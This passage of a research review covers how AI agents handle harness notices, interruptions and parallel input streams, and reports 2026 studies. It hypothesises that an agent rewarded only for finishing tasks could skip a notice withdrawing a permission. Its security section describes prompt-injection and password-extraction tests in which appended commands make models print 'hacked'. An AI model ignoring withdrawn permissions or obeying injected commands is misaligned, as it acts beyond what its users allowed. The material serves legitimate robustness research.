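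This could matter for a job notice if the agent treats the notice as a new goal and, for instance, drops the user's request to investigate two failed tests. The malware reminder differs because it sets a constraint that conflicts with the user's goal.

### Training on honest events

Agents could get better at handling honest messages that arrive while they work. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 200 tasks in which a main agent hands parts of the job to subagents and continues working. The subagents' results are honest, but some are out of date, incomplete or repeated. In one task, an old offer from a seller arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement for $42, and the agent should leave the agreement unchanged.

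All nine agents did worse when results arrived one at a time than when they arrived together at the end, completing an average of 26.0% of tasks instead of 29.7%. The cause could be distraction, but it could also be stopping too early, since some agents finished before they had used results they needed. Zeng and colleagues also scored each response to a new result from 0 to 100, and the average for repeated reports was only 8.6.

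Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plan after every result raised this score by only 2.6 to 3.5 points. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), six strong models working on websites often kept acting on outdated assumptions after the user changed the request. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) gives a likely reason for such problems: developers train models on conversations where each side waits for the other.

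Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, trained a model on interruptions. Their voice agent, based on Qwen3-8B, receives the user's request in fragments and can think or call a tool before the user has finished speaking. Its harness interrupts the model's reasoning to deliver a new fragment of speech, a tool result, a warning that the agent's own speech is about to run out, or an interjection by the user. Each time, the harness closes the reasoning, adds the message as an ordinary chat turn and lets the model continue.

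Of 200 tasks with definite answers, the model completed 48% before training and an average of 73% after several rounds of training. The last round used reinforcement learning in a simulator that delivered these messages at realistic times. Li and Shi also saw no case in which a message between turns made the agent answer too early or take back something it had said.

This is encouraging, but the study did not give a second copy of the model the same training without interruptions, so part of the gain could be better question answering, especially since in one round the model learned from another model four times its size. Most of the messages also contained something the task required, so the model got little practice at carrying on as before, which is often the correct response to a token count.

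The results depended heavily on the reward. If a user asks about the weather in Denver and keeps talking, the agent can look up the forecast before the user has finished. Before the last round of training, the model did this in every such episode. When the reward covered correct answers but not timing, the share fell to 21%. With a reward for timing, it was 61%. Similarly, a model rewarded only for finishing tasks might learn to skip a notice that the user has withdrawn a permission, because reading it doesn't raise its score.

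Training could also teach a model which messages need a response. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on two kinds of events, records of what has happened and requests for a decision. If the situation changes while the model is writing, the software rejects its action as out of date, and the model reads the newer events before deciding again. The model negotiated about as well as GPT-4.1, but its score reflects the whole training method, not just the format of the events.

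*Continuous Interaction Diffusion* (2026) proposes randomly varying when events arrive during training. Until a fact arrives, the model should leave the question open instead of inventing an answer, and afterward it should revise only what the fact affects.

A training set for harness notices could combine these ideas by using the same notice in situations that call for different responses. A program could check that the agent saved its work when it had 3,000 tokens left, and that it still ran the tests when it had 160,000 left. The closest published example seems to be Cheng and colleagues' training on timestamps, which covered only the decision whether to repeat a tool call.

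### One stream for each role

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single sequence with a table. Each column is a stream for one role, each row is one step of the model, and cells can be empty. Some columns, such as the user's, contain text from outside, and the model writes others, such as its reply and its reasoning.

In the following invented example, each word is one token, and the notice means that the server has gone offline.

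| Step | User | Notices | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Deploy | – | – |
| 1 | it | offline | Deploying |
| 2 | now | – | Wait |

In an ordinary agent, the notice cannot reach the model until the model finishes its message. Here the notice arrives while the model is writing, so the model can change course at the next step.

The model marks which stream a token belongs to by adding a learned vector for that stream to the token's embedding, as with the role vectors described earlier. Each stream also has its own position counter, which starts at zero. In a single sequence, a long notice pushes the user's next word further from the previous one. With separate counters, "it", "offline" and "Deploying" all have position 1, which indicates that they occurred at the same time.

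The attention rule determines what the model can use when it chooses a token. At step *t*, it can use every token from earlier steps, in all streams, but nothing from the same step or later. When it chooses "Deploying" at step 1, it can see only "Deploy". At step 2 it can see "Deploy", "it", "offline" and "Deploying", which is enough to write "Wait", but it can't yet see "now". (The training software uses a faster approximation that lets some tokens see others in the same row. Su and colleagues consider this harmless.)

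Training then increases the probability of the correct tokens by reducing this loss:

> L = Σₕ (1/|Tₕ|) Σₜ −log p(token at step t of stream h)

For each stream *h*, the formula averages the loss over Tₕ, the set of steps that count in that stream, then adds up the averages. If the model gave "Deploying" a probability of 0.5 and "Wait" a probability of 0.25, its own stream would contribute (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04, since the empty cell doesn't count. The averaging gives a stream with ten tokens as much weight as one with a thousand.

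Very little text exists in this form, so Su and colleagues had language models write it, mostly by converting existing material. Another model checked that no reply used information from a later step.

In one example, a harmless message interrupted a model with 27 billion parameters and ten streams. The model had begun to respond to a request for a 500-word essay on caffeine and sleep when the user asked for a haiku about a cat instead. Within a few rows, it dropped the essay and started on the haiku. But this is a single example, and the message came from the user, not the harness.

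### What the security test shows

Su and colleagues tested how well two smaller models resist attacks. They trained one version of each model with separate streams for the system, the user and the reply, and another version on the same data in a single stream. Neither version was trained to resist attacks. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, single → separate streams | Qwen3-4B, single → separate streams |
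|---|---|---|
| StruQ, in-distribution | 76.0% → 42.2% | 80.7% → 41.9% |
| TensorTrust | 75.6% → 54.8% | 74.6% → 47.1% |
| Gandalf | 97.6% → 96.2% | 98.8% → 95.7% |

In the StruQ test, the attacker adds a command to print the word "hacked" to the end of the data the model processes, and the attack succeeds if the word appears in the reply. Separate streams nearly halved the success rate. They made almost no difference on Gandalf, where the attacker tries to extract a password. The models with separate streams followed ordinary instructions about as well as the others or better, so their resistance doesn't seem to come from ignoring instructions in general.

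The comparison changed the stream vectors, the position counters and the timing together, so it can't show which of them helped. This matters for developers because adding role vectors to an ordinary model is much easier than adding parallel streams.

More importantly for harness messages, none of the tests included honest notices. A model that ignored its notice stream would do very well on StruQ but miss every warning that the server was offline. Parallel streams could also make distraction worse, since a notice can arrive while the model is in the middle of writing a sentence. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small and had very little training data by current standards. The 27-billion-parameter model learned from only 3,864 conversations, and the attack tests did not include it.

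A related design can work in a much larger model. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* describes a system with 276 billion parameters, trained from the start to alternate between 200 milliseconds of input and 200 milliseconds of output. On a test of spoken conversation with interruptions, background speech and remarks meant for someone else, the system scored 77.8, while six other configurations scored between 39.0 and 54.3.

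That test partly measures whether a system can ignore harmless input, as agents often have to do with notices. However, the systems come from different companies and differ in many ways besides their streams. Background speech may also be easier to ignore than a message addressed to the agent.

### When a model depends on its training harness

Training on harness messages can also make a model dependent on them. *Weird system prompt artefacts*, a post on the blog of the software company nilenso, points to a line in the Codex prompt that tells the model to edit files with a tool called apply_patch and "NEVER try applypatch or apply-patch". The coding tool Cursor has a similar correction. The post suggests that the model still uses older names that the tool had in the training harness.

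The post presents this as an inference. It is based on two facts, that models rarely get the names of other tools wrong and that two products needed to correct the same name. The model could have picked up the wrong names elsewhere, and only its developers have the training records that would settle the question.

Measurements in *Orchard* (2026) give stronger evidence that models depend on the harness used in training. Coding models solved 53.5 to 57.9% of problems in the harness that produced their training data, but only 19.0 to 28.0% in a different one. The models seem to have learned the original harness's tool formats, the structure of its tool output and its conventions for each turn.

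Reminders could create the same problem. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model can come to rely on messages from its training harness to decide when to review its work and when to stop. In a harness without such messages, it may fail to plan for itself. Luo and colleagues' approach may avoid this by training a model to act as if it had received reminders, without showing it any.

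Another solution is to vary the harness during training. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of each of five parts of a harness: the system prompt, the tool list, the tool output, context management and the workflow. They trained on 18 of the 243 possible combinations, chosen so that each pair of versions from different parts appeared in exactly two of the 18.

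Some tool lists had meaningless names and tools that did nothing. Some tool outputs had simulated infrastructure text added, so this is one of the few experiments that trained models on the kind of harmless text a harness adds. The table shows the results for a 30-billion-parameter model on one set of office-style tasks.

| Harness used in the test | Trained in one harness | Trained in 18 harnesses |
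|---|---|---|
| The single training harness | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| 18 new combinations | 48.1% | 58.6% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 49.6% |

The model trained in a single harness lost nearly 12 points in the new combinations, while the second model lost one point. The new combinations reused parts that the second model had seen in training, so Claude Code is the harder test. The gain in Claude Code was 3.6 points on these tasks and ranged from almost nothing to 10.5 points across other tasks, models and training methods.

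More variety did not always help, since a smaller model given the same amount of training did worse when trained on all 243 combinations than on the chosen 18. Bai and colleagues varied all five parts together, so their results can't show whether the added text in tool outputs made any difference. When they compared six skills, reading tool output improved less than keeping track of progress, following procedures and recovering from errors. Much of the benefit may therefore have had little to do with the added text.

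### Training in a minimal harness

A simpler harness would give a model less to depend on. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness as a Language*, built one called JAZ, in which the model writes code and can hand work to copies of itself. That code can access everything the model sees, including the model's own history. They suggest training a model in a harness like this, so that it learns to build its own tools and workflows instead of relying on those developers design.

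The JAZ experiments did not test this proposal, because they changed only the prompts and the harness. In a simulated college year with 1,284 tasks, GPT-5.4 nano with JAZ passed 72.5% of the tasks that depended on information from much earlier. It passed 38.5% in a similar harness that did not make the history available to the code, and at most 66.6% in a system designed for long-term memory. These results show that a minimal harness can support long and difficult work, but they do not show what a model would learn by training in one.

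Even JAZ needed harness messages in these tests. When the context reached a certain size, JAZ added a user message that told the agent to pass the remaining work to a copy of itself and included a code template for doing so. JAZ also made the agent keep working if it tried to stop before attempting every task.

*Orchard*'s models did slightly better when they moved from a richer harness to a simpler one than in the opposite direction. A model trained only in a minimal harness might therefore do badly in Claude Code or Codex, where it would meet many kinds of message for the first time. KAT-Coder's training uses both kinds of harness. Some give the model a clean and simple record of its work, and others shorten, compress or rearrange the context.
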